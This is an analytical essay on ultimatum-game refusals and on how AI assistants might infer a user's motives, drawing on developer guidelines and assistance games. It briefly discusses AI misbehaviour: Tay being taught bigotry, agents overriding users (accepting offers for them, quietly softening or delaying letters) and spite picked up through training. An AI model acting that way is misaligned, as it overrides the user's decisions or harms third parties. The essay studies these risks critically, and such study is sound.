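An observer who treats these answers as ordinary choices will overestimate how much people dislike unequal splits. A responder with an α of 1/4 in the Fehr–Schmidt model values accepting $2 out of $10 at 2 − 6 × 1/4 = $0.50 and refusing at nothing, so they normally accept. But if an AI is learning from the answer, and teaching it to be fair is worth $1 to them, they will refuse. An observer who ignores this teaching motive will infer an α of at least 1/3, and an AI agent acting on that estimate would refuse $2 offers that the person would have accepted.

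Observing the same person after the training ends may not reveal the error, because the change persists. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit. People may also come to see themselves as people who refuse such offers, or may want to be consistent. Whichever explanation is right, a fair comparison needs choices made before the training or by people who have never trained an AI.

The opposite view is that the extra refusals are the most useful part of the record, because someone who turns down $2 so that an AI learns to make fair offers is showing how they want it to behave, while accepting the $2 shows only that a person would rather have the money. Some people refused even though they would never meet the AI, which supports this view. Kool's suggestion that participants may not have been thinking about the consequences counts against it.

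People also sometimes teach AI systems bad lessons. Treiman and colleagues (2023) describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

The two views answer different questions. A developer building an AI to propose splits may want to know what people try to teach it. If the developer is instead building an agent to bargain for one person, they need to know which offers that person would accept when there is nobody to teach, and refusals meant to teach an AI could mislead the agent.

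### When the offer comes from an AI

People may also react differently to an offer because an AI made it. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) tested this with 626 people, who each answered one offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. It found that 49.2% accepted when they believed the proposer was an AI, compared with 37.5% when they believed it was a person.

The paper's explanation is that people see AI as driven by reason rather than feeling, and become more calculating when they deal with it. Participants rated the AI proposer as more reason-driven, and those ratings were statistically linked to acceptance. But they gave the ratings after deciding, so some may have adjusted their view of the proposer to justify their decision. The paper acknowledges this, and also that people may hold an AI less responsible for an unfair offer or not expect it to follow social norms.

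Negative reciprocity or inequity aversion could also explain the difference, as in the earlier experiments with computer proposers. But about half of the participants still refused 10 cents from the AI, so most of the reluctance did not depend on believing that a person had made the offer.

If inequity aversion is part of the explanation, people's choices should depend on who receives the AI's share. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment in which the machine's earnings stayed with the machine or went to its programmer, another participant or nobody, depending on the group. One group was not told where the earnings went and had to guess.

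*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) examined the question in a longer bargaining game with 78 participants in Osaka. Two players divided 100 points, and a responder who refused the opening offer could make a counteroffer. After a refusal, the responder's points were worth only 40% as much. The AI, GPT-5.4, almost always opened by offering 40 points. Even a counteroffer that gave the responder all 100 points would have been worth only 40, so refusing that offer could not earn them more money.

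| Who made the opening offer | Unfair offers accepted |
|---|---|
| A person | 85.3% |
| An AI whose points went to nobody | 86.0% |
| An AI whose points could go to another participant | 97.6% |

When nobody would receive the AI's points, responders treated unfair offers from the AI and from a person almost identically. Those who refused the AI gave up money even though no person had made the offer or would have profited from it. Their refusals are not easily explained by a wish to punish an unkind person or a dislike of another person's gain.

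Responders almost stopped refusing offers when another participant could benefit. Spite and inequity aversion predict the opposite, since an unequal split should bother people more when a person receives the larger share. A better explanation, similar to the one Fu and colleagues favour, is that responders did not want to hurt someone who had played no part in making the offer.

However, Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, without saying outright that the AI's points could go to someone else. If participants thought this meant the AI they were facing, they had a selfish reason to accept. For example, if they expected an even chance of receiving their own 40 points or the AI's 60, accepting would be worth 50 on average. The figures also come from only 26 people in each group, who each responded to several offers. And an offer of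 40% is much less insulting than $2 out of $10.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people are more tolerant of an AI than of a person. Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI proposers in their first 2023 experiment. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that, in all five games it tested, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI.

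The number of rounds may explain some of the disagreement. In a single round, people have no reason to try to change the proposer's behaviour, and *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* used one round for this reason. Over many rounds, people may refuse an AI's low offers, hoping it will learn to make better ones.

If the single-round result holds more widely, an AI that learns only from answers to its own offers will underestimate how often people refuse each other's offers. In that experiment, its data would have included 51% of people refusing 10 cents out of a dollar, while 63% refused the same offer from a person.

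## What an AI should do when several motives fit

Suppose a user and a former business partner have $10,000 in a joint account, and the bank will release it only when they agree on how to divide it. The partner offers the user $2,000 and would keep $8,000. The user refuses, then writes to an AI assistant, "I said no. Help me deal with this."

The shares are the same as in the $2 offer, but after this refusal the user can still make a counter-offer, ask for something other than money, wait, or tell other people. The kind of help the assistant should give depends on why the user refused. The probabilities in the table are invented.

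| Motive | Probability | Help it calls for | What may go wrong if the motive was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.4 | A counter-offer closer to $5,000 each | A user who wanted an apology ends up haggling over money |
| Reciprocity | 0.3 | A request that the partner acknowledge a wrong | The request offends a partner who was ready to pay more |
| Anger | 0.2 | Perhaps a few days before replying | The partner takes the silence as a final no |
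| Reputation | 0.1 | Terms that other people can see | The user loses money the partner would have paid for confidentiality |

Real users may have several of these motives at once. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each user has only one.

### Acting on the likeliest motive

The assistant could assume the most likely motive and draft a counter-offer of $5,000 each. This is quick, needs no further input from the user, and works well when one motive is far more likely than the rest.

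Let the right help be worth 10 to the user and the wrong help −5, because it wastes time and may sour the negotiation. If the likeliest motive has probability p, a guess is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

When p is 0.4, that comes to 1, barely better than doing nothing. If p is below one third, the user would be better off without the assistant.

An assistant that always acts on the most likely motive gives everyone in this position the same letter, so the 60% of users with other motives never get the right help.

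### Help that suits every motive

Some help is acceptable whatever the motive. The assistant could list what each partner paid into the account and draft a short reply saying that $2,000 is not enough and asking how the partner arrived at that figure. This gives a fair-minded user a basis for a better split and the partner a chance to apologise. An angry user can wait before sending the reply, and a user who cares about reputation has a written record.

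Suppose this help is worth 4, another invented number, under every motive. It is then better than guessing unless the most likely motive has a probability above 0.6. It is most attractive when the motives call for much of the same work and a mistake would be hard to undo.

Help meant to suit every plausible motive may not give anyone quite what they need. If the partner's offer expires tonight, the assistant can't both give the user time, in case they are angry, and get a counter-offer in before the deadline, in case they are fair-minded. The policy also depends on which motives the assistant considers plausible. A spiteful user who wants the partner to get nothing would reject any settlement, so if the assistant had to satisfy that motive too, it could hardly help at all. It therefore still has to guess which motives are unlikely enough to leave out.

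### What a question is worth

The assistant could also ask. Say a question costs the user 1 in time and patience, and r is the chance that the answer leads to the right help. Asking is then worth

10r − 5(1 − r) − 1 = 15r − 6

This is more than the 1 from guessing when r is above 7/15 (about 0.47), and more than the value of the help that suits every motive when r is above 2/3.

For other values of p, asking is better than guessing when r is greater than p + 1/15, so an answer only has to raise the chance of the right help by about seven percentage points. But if the assistant is already more than 93% sure of the motive, even a perfect answer isn't worth the interruption.

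Users may not answer candidly. Suppose that everyone moved by fairness says so, and that half of the others also claim to want what's fair, because it sounds better than wanting an apology or being furious. The rest name their real motive. If the assistant goes by the answer, r is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and asking is worth 4.5. Asking beats guessing if more than one in nine of the users with other motives are candid. If none of them are, the assistant learns nothing and the question leaves the user worse off by 1.

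Valuing a question by how much its answer improves the decision has a long history. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for designing systems that share work with people. Under these principles, a system uses dialogue to resolve important uncertainties about the user's goals but takes the burden of that dialogue into account. The paper's experiments train assistants to ask for clarification within the amount of effort users choose to spend.

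Questions are less useful when the user can easily correct a mistake. To decide whether to ask, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the expected benefit of an answer with what it could learn by acting and letting the user correct it.

Suppose the user is certain to notice a wrong draft, and the effort of fixing it subtracts 3 from the value of a correct one. A wrong draft is then worth 7 instead of −5. Guessing is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, and asking with an r of 0.7 is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 − 1 = 8.1, so it is slightly better for the assistant to start writing. If it were about to send the letter to the partner, the original numbers would apply and it should ask.

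It may also find evidence without bothering the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) includes instructions for a model deciding whether to ask a question. The model may ask only one concise question about what the user intends, and must not ask about anything it could look up with its tools. If the user in the settlement case is willing to let the assistant read earlier emails, those might show that the user has already demanded an apology, or that the partner took the figure from a contract they both signed.

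### Whether people know why they refused

People are often bad at saying what moved them, which limits the value of asking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people did not notice the swap, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had actually rejected.

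The ultimatum game raises similar doubts. Srivastava and colleagues' experiment suggests that whether people refuse an offer depends partly on what they think has made them angry, and they can be wrong about that. Tham and colleagues' participants gave three different motives similar ratings, perhaps because they had all three or couldn't tell them apart.

People may also be poor at predicting their own choices. Aina and colleagues found a gap between decisions made in advance and decisions made after the offer arrived, so a user who calmly says they would accept $4,000 may turn it down when the partner offers it.

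Asking can still be useful. Someone who turns down $2,000 has probably thought about it and can point to facts, such as a promise the partner broke, whereas people choosing between identical stockings have no real difference to report. In the invented example, answers also need to lead to the right help only about half the time for asking to be worthwhile.

People can misstate why they made a choice and still accurately describe what they value. A user who refused a split in a rage may say they refused because it was unfair. That may not be why they refused, but they may still stand by wanting a fair split on reflection. The assistant is helping with what happens next, so what the user would stand by matters more than what they felt when they refused.

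The AI would therefore do better to ask about terms than about motives. "Would you take $5,000 without an apology?" is easier to answer than "Why did you refuse?", and the AI can draft a letter from the answer. "Would you have accepted $2,000 if a mediator had set it?" comes closer to testing the motive, much as a lottery does in laboratory experiments. Asking "Are you just angry?" would probably get a denial and annoy the user.

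### Doing what the user asked

An assistant can also follow the request without inferring a motive. If the user had written, "Draft a letter rejecting the $2,000 and asking for $5,000," the assistant would have little need to infer one. Suppose a request that specific has a 90% chance of describing the help the user wants. Following it is worth 15 × 0.9 − 5 = 8.5, and asking a question first could add at most 0.5.

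This policy also respects the user's privacy and judgement. People don't owe an assistant an explanation for refusing money, and an assistant that never forms a view of their motives can't patronise them on the basis of one.

But "Help me deal with this" is too vague to follow in this way. A user may also ask for something specific that they will soon regret, such as a letter saying they would rather leave the money in the bank forever than let the partner have a cent. If the assistant writes the letter and sends it immediately, the user may lose a settlement they would have welcomed a week later.

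In most cases, the assistant should carry out a specific request and mention any serious consequence the user may have missed. For a vague request, it should do the work that suits every motive and ask one question about terms before anything goes to the partner. It can reasonably act on the most likely motive alone when writing a draft the user will read, but not when it will send the letter itself.

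### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, says that Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. In the settlement case, a one-line rejection letter would be too literal a response, and a plan to expose the partner's conduct would be too liberal.

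Claude should also look for the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. This amounts to acting on the most likely motive unless the case is unclear, but Askell and colleagues give no rule for deciding which cases are unclear. Comparing r with p + 1/15 is one possible rule, though an assistant can only estimate these numbers.

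Other parts of the constitution support different responses. Claude should pay attention to a user's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing, which requires some theory of why they refused. It should also respect their right to make decisions about their own life, which is a reason to stop theorising about their motives and write the letter. In a negotiation, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude could therefore help the user push for $5,000, or even $7,000, but should not invent a rival claim to the account to frighten the partner.

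Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and calls it a living document, but warns that Claude's outputs may not always match it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, which means understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need this understanding because they increasingly face situations their instructions don't address.

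OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally, and equally against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). OpenAI says GPT should consider how a person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

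This is good advice for the settlement. If the assistant suspects anger, it can suggest leaving the letter until tomorrow. Even if it predicts that the user will calm down, it should not quietly soften the letter or delay sending it. If the user still wants to send the letter now, the choice is theirs.

Mowshowitz also reports that GPT should try to cover the different interpretations of an ambiguous question, and should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. But he complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since a short delay usually does little harm. It would be harder if the partner's offer expired that night.

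An earlier version of the Model Spec, dated 27 October 2025, covers good faith more fully. In it, OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume that users have goals similar to those of an average, reasonable person, to interpret requests as well-intentioned, and to presume a weak preference for kindness and truth unless there is evidence to the contrary. Instructions can override these defaults. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

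It is sensible for an assistant to start by assuming good faith, because it is then less likely to infer spite from a single refusal. The average person is a less reliable guide, because typical behavior differs so much between groups. An assistant that took the American students as typical might try to talk the user out of a refusal that most of the Kenyan farmers would have made.

In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI favoured responding to unclear requests with an answer that works under several interpretations, or with a safe guess that states its assumptions, and asking questions where appropriate. When a model acts in the world and the user's goals are unclear, it should limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. A model helping someone through a difficult situation with a peer could suggest ways to approach the peer, but must never contact them on its own initiative. An assistant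 following this guidance would not write to the business partner unless the user asked it to.

The guidance describes a goal that models fall short of. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several causes, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. It adds that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Constantin reports that OpenAI's models still do not fully reflect the October 2026 version.

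### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a formal model of an assistant that does not know what its user wants. It describes a game between a human and a robot, now called an assistance game, in which both players receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a fixed quantity, θ, that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

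In the settlement, the user's goal θ could be an even split, an acknowledgement, time or public terms. The user sends a message, and the assistant updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and responds with a draft, a question or a suggestion to wait. The user then replies, and both players' payoffs depend on how well the result serves the user's actual goal.

The human and the robot share a payoff, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore did not have to add teaching and learning as separate aims. In this game, the robot can guess, play safe or ask, and it chooses whichever has the highest expected payoff. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses this framework to decide when to ask.

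A shared payoff also changes what the human's choices mean. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the solutions to larger games, the human deliberately teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. For example, a user who most wants an acknowledgement might reject a draft that asks only for $5,000, even though they would have sent it if they had no other option. A robot that took the rejection as an ordinary choice would conclude that the user prefers no letter to that one, while a robot in an assistance game would allow that the user may be showing it what the draft lacks.

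The game is hard to solve exactly. The original method considers every plan that assigns the human an action for each possible goal. With three possible messages and four goals, there are 3⁴ = 81 plans for a single move, and with twenty goals, about 3.5 billion. Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Their method also drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

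The more serious objection is that a real user may not know θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective and that both players know the robot's starting probabilities. A user who has just turned down $2,000 may be unsure what they want, and probably doesn't know what the assistant believes about them.

θ is also fixed, whereas anger fades. If θ represents what the user wants this evening, the assistant should help send the furious letter. If θ represents what they would want on reflection, the user has not yet worked it out and can't simply teach it to the assistant. Allowing for human error helps only if the assistant has a good model of the error, and as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone can't supply one.

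An assistant that stays uncertain about a user's motive can still misread it if the true motive isn't on its list. Suppose the user mainly wants to avoid being treated as the junior partner, and the assistant considers only the four motives in the table. Each new message will shift its probabilities among those four, and it may become confident in one even though all are wrong. It should keep some probability for motives it hasn't thought of, and treat repeated rejection of its drafts as a sign that it has missed one.

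Shared payoffs poorly describe an assistant that serves both business partners. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that act for several people with different interests, and argues that strategic behaviour by those people can make it harder to learn what they want. If the assistant tries to maximise the total benefit, each partner has a reason to exaggerate. The user might say that anything below $6,000 would be unbearable, and would give up nothing by saying so.

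Fickinger and colleagues analyse a game in which people first show their preferences by choosing options for themselves, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Someone who picks a worse option to mislead the robot has to live with it, and the paper explores how far this discourages people from misleading it. By the same reasoning, a refusal that really cost the user $2,000 would be more credible than a complaint. But this user may have expected a better offer within days. If so, refusing cost them very little and is only weak evidence of how much they mind the split.

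## Which misreadings of values do the most harm

If an AI agent mistakes a responder's sense of fairness for anger, the error may cost that person $2, or nothing. Other misreadings can wreck a negotiation, or teach a system to hurt people. Four tests help to compare them:

- Size: how much does each affected person lose?
- Reach: how many people does the error affect?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the damage?
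- Concealment: does the error hide the evidence that would correct it?

Concealment matters because it makes errors last longer. Suppose a mistake costs each of a million users $2 a month. If the developer notices after one month, the total is $2 million. If the mistake obscures the evidence of itself and goes unnoticed for two years, the total is $48 million. Some losses, such as the end of a friendship, are permanent even if the developer notices at once. Askell and colleagues apply a similar test to AI as a whole, arguing that humanity doesn't need to get everything right but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from.

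### Taking a principle for a price

Suppose the business partner's $2,000 offer requires the user to sign a statement that they contributed nothing to the firm. The user refuses. An agent that mistakes the refusal for haggling asks for $4,000, then $6,000. But the user would not sign for any sum, and resents that the agent tried to sell their word.

Psychologists call a value sacred when a person won't trade it for any amount of money or other material benefit. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people were morally outraged by trade-offs that put a price on such values.

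*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether a better offer can make things worse. The study surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some said no benefit could ever justify it. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

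Each participant reacted to one version of a peace deal, chosen at random from three. In one basic version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no refugees. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The added benefits reduced opposition among non-absolutists but increased anger, disgust and support for violent resistance among absolutists. The symbolic concession, by contrast, cut the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters, even though the basic deal already ruled out absorbing refugees. A similar gesture from Israel roughly halved the odds of intense anger among absolutist students. The gestures did not seem to make participants more confident that the deals would work.

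The deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed statistical tests, which make it easier to confirm an expected result. But they assigned the deals at random, so the extra anger among absolutists was probably a response to the added benefits.

Several of the same researchers repeated the test in Iran (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*). They asked 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. For 14% of them, Iran's nuclear programme was sacred. Adding $40 billion for Iran, or a threat of sanctions, made these people approve of the deal less and expect more public anger. Neither addition made a difference to the rest.

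A parallel experiment on nuclear weapons found no such backfire, but only 75 of its participants held the weapons programme sacred, which may have been too few to detect one. The difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. The participants were mostly male graduates recruited online, so the 14% may not hold for Iran as a whole.

Another research group has tested whether people stick to such refusals as the costs rise. In July 2022, 79% of Ukrainians in a survey experiment rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could choose a war strategy that avoided it. Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in the winter of 2024–25. This time, 76% rejected such a government at the original costs and 77% did at much higher ones, which included up to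 160,000 military deaths in a year. When a Russian-controlled government was ruled out, the share who insisted on keeping all of Ukraine's territory fell from 72% to 65%.

These results support the idea that some refusals are unaffected by the losses they bring, but not the idea that payment backfires, because nobody offered the Ukrainians money. They also show that a seemingly absolute refusal can soften within a few years.

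Material benefits still matter in conflicts over sacred things. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* compared 256 possible deals and found 55 that both Israelis and Palestinians valued above the status quo. The most popular deals brought improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement. Deals with those improvements generally did better than deals that offered a Palestinian state with more territory.

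Nearly everyone in the ultimatum game accepts once the offer is large enough, so an agent that treated every refusal as sacred would be wrong more often than one that asked for more money. In the experiments, the researchers identified absolutists by asking whether any benefit would be great enough. To tell whether a refusal is absolute, an agent could ask its user the same question before naming a figure.

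### Correcting a principle as if it were a mistake

An agent that counts only money sees a user who turns down $2 on principle as wasting $2. It may try to help by accepting every positive offer for them, and it would see each acceptance as an improvement because $2 is more than nothing.

The harm comes through later offers because, as in Nowak and colleagues' reputation model, proposers offer less to someone they know accepts little. Suppose the user used to refuse anything below $4, so proposers offered $4. The agent takes over and accepts $4 from the first proposer, but each later proposer sees the last deal and offers 10 cents less, until the fortieth offers 10 cents. Over the 40 deals the user receives $82, when they would have received $160 by continuing to refuse anything below $4.

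The problem would not show up in the agent's records. They contain 40 acceptances, each of which brought in more at the time than a refusal would have. The agent never refuses, so it never finds out what refusing would have earned.

A popular agent would harm more people. If a million people use it, proposers don't need to learn about each person. They can get a copy, find the lowest offer it will accept, and make that offer to everyone it represents, including people who have never accepted a bad deal.

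In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton raise the related worry that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be fairly small, partly because other parties may not know what has shaped the AI's preferences. That reason is weaker for an agent that anyone can buy and test.

All of this is argument, and the $82 comes from invented numbers. The nearest experimental support is Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that responders demand more when later proposers can see their record. It shows that people expect low demands to hurt them, but the experiment didn't involve agents that accept offers on someone's behalf.

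Some refusals are mistakes, and an agent that never questioned them would fail the responder who expected a second round. Askell and colleagues give an example from programming. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. A bargaining agent could likewise point out that there is no second round, then refuse the $2 if the user still wants to.

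### Serving anger or spite as a lasting value

On the evening of the refusal, the user writes to the assistant, "I'd rather the bank kept the money than let her have a cent." A week later, they would happily accept an offer of $5,000. An assistant that had recorded the remark as one of the user's values might turn down that offer for them, or look for other ways to make the partner lose money.

In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, with two corrections. He counted the preferences people would have if they were well informed, careful and calm, and he left out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, even those that would survive reflection. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone,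 and that wishing a person well can't oblige us to help them hurt somebody else.

Without the second correction, even mild resentment among bystanders can outweigh the players' gains. Suppose a proposer gets $8 and a responder gets $2, and we add up everyone's satisfaction in dollars. If six bystanders with no stake in the game each resent the proposer's gain at 25 cents per dollar, their resentment subtracts 6 × $2 = $12 from a total of $10. A system that maximised the sum would therefore destroy the money.

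The economist Yew-Kwang Ng goes further, arguing that social evaluation should leave out altruism as well as malice where these concerns don't affect the person's own happiness. One attraction of leaving out such altruism is that it avoids double counting. A sum of everyone's welfare already includes each person's gains, so if an onlooker wants someone else to gain but is no happier when they do, counting that wish as well would count the gain twice.

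One objection to discarding some preferences is that someone has to decide which ones. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that Harsanyi's exclusion of choices made in haste or strong excitement is inconsistent with the rest of his theory and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The concern is at least as serious when the excluded preferences are malicious, because an AI that discards its user's "antisocial" wishes is judging the user's character.

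It would also judge on poor information. A spiteful responder and one who dislikes being behind refuse the same low offers, so a system can't tell from those refusals whose preferences Harsanyi's rule would exclude. The rule excludes envy, and an unsympathetic observer could call any objection to an $8–$2 split envious. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from punishing someone for breaking a social norm, and points to games in which players can destroy each other's money. These games are more informative than a refused offer because the victim need not have done anything wrong.

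Harsanyi's rule is also meant for decisions that weigh everybody's interests, whereas an assistant usually acts for one person. If the user wants to give up their own $2 out of resentment, the assistant can send the refusal they asked for without treating resentment as a standing goal or looking for other ways to hurt the partner.

The risk grows if developers train systems on such choices. Macé and colleagues define spite, which includes vengefulness, as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. They warn that an AI trained to imitate a person who retaliates even when retaliation brings no benefit may acquire a spiteful goal. The refused $2 is a small example of the behavior such an AI would imitate.

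A spiteful AI would have less reason to avoid conflict. Suppose two AIs can split $10 evenly or fight and end up with $2 each. An AI that cares only about its own money loses $3 by fighting. An AI that also subtracts 80 cents for every dollar the other gets values settling at 5 − 4 = $1 and fighting at 2 − 1.60 = $0.40, so it loses only 60 cents by fighting. A slight chance of winning outright could then be enough to make it fight.

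Macé and colleagues suggest reducing spite in AIs by filtering the training data, telling human demonstrators which behaviour to show, and not selecting AIs by how far they outperform each other. They acknowledge that we want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and that nobody yet has a good test for telling useful punishment from spite. They offer an argument rather than experimental results, and they are not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong.

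### Taking fairness for hostility

An observer with the wrong list of options can become almost certain that a fair-minded responder is spiteful. People in conflict make a similar inference without using an algorithm.

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked members of opposed groups to rate how much love of one's own group and hatred of the other group motivated each side to take part in the conflict or support violence. A higher number means a stronger motive, and the American figures are not comparable with the others.

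| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

People in all three samples thought their own side acted more from love than from hate, and their opponents more from hate than from love. Waytz and colleagues call this a bias but mean only a tendency, since people may flatter themselves when they describe their own motives.

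In the last two rows, Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost exactly what Palestinians reported about themselves (3.29), but underestimated love by the Palestinians' own account (2.23 against 3.34). An observer can therefore be right that an opponent is hostile and still miss the motive that a settlement could satisfy. Palestinians, on the other hand, saw much more hatred in Israelis than Israelis reported (3.45 against 2.30).

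Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found that Democrats and Republicans who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but did not view their own party differently. The pattern appeared in two samples of more than 600 people each, and again three months later among 500 people from the second sample. The studies were not preregistered, and they can't show whether threat causes the harsher judgement or follows from it.

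The link to behaviour is weaker. In another Israeli sample, people who saw more hate than love in Palestinians were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. They may also have had other reasons not to negotiate.

Waytz and colleagues offered some Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party's motives correctly. Those offered the money rated the other party's hate at 4.35 and its love at 4.70, compared with 5.27 and 3.89 among those who weren't. The offer also made people slightly more optimistic about resolving the conflict. Some participants may have guessed which answer would earn the money, but the result suggests that people can give a more generous account of an opponent when they have a reason to try.

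An AI assistant usually hears one side of a dispute. If the user says their partner is out to hurt them, the assistant may write a colder letter, and the partner's assistant may then read it as hostile and write a hostile reply. Each side's suspicion would produce evidence that seems to confirm it. This extrapolates from political groups to two former colleagues, but the remedy takes little effort. Before drafting, the assistant could ask, "What would your partner say her reason was?"

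### Giving everyone the average motive

A system that knows little about a user may assume they are typical, but there may be no typical person. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, everyone has an α of 0, 0.5, 1 or 4, so nobody has the average of 0.85. An agent that used that average for everyone would refuse any offer below about $3.15 out of $10.

| Offer | What the agent does | Whom it gets wrong |
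|---|---|---|
| $2 | Refuses | The 30% with an α of 0 |
| $3 | Refuses | The 60% with an α of 0 or 0.5 |
| $4 | Accepts | The 10% with an α of 4 |

Averages can also hide the people who react most strongly. In the Iranian experiment on nuclear energy, the incentives and threats had no significant effect on approval across the whole sample, but they angered one person in seven. An analyst who looked only at the overall result would conclude that they were harmless. The angered minority was more religious than other participants and felt closer to the government, so a policymaker had particular reason to care how it would react.

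Most users lose a few dollars at a time, but the agent's decisions can also hide the differences between users that it overlooked. Once it has refused $3 on everyone's behalf, its records show everyone refusing $3, and a later system that learns from those records will find no sign that most of these people would have accepted. The Iranian data are experimental evidence that averages can mislead, but this effect of agents' records on later systems is so far only an argument.

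### Whether overriding people or amplifying them is worse

The table applies the four tests to all five errors. The entries are judgements, and the last column gives the kind of support for them.

| Error | Size | Reach | Reversible? | Concealed? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle taken for a price | Large if the value is sacred | 14% to about 80% of the groups surveyed | Partly, since insults linger | Rarely, because people get angry | Experiments with hypothetical deals |
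| Principle taken for a mistake | Small at first, then growing | Everyone the agent represents | Mostly, once someone notices | Yes | Argument, with indirect experimental support |
| Anger or spite taken for a value | Very large at worst | The user's opponents, or far more people if training spreads it | Often not | Sometimes | Argument |
| Fairness taken for hostility | Moderate to large | Both sides of a dispute | Sometimes | Yes, if it provokes hostility | Experiments on beliefs, argument about effects |
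| Average motive given to everyone | Small for most people | Everyone unlike the average | Usually | Yes | Experiments on averages, argument about agents |

No misreading is worst by every criterion, so the ranking depends on which criteria matter most. Some people most fear a system that overrides its users for their own good. They can argue that one developer's idea of a sensible choice could replace the judgement of millions of people, who would never see the offers they might have had. Others most fear a system that amplifies its users' worst impulses, because the harm can be large and hard to reverse, and much of it falls on people who never agreed to deal with the AI.

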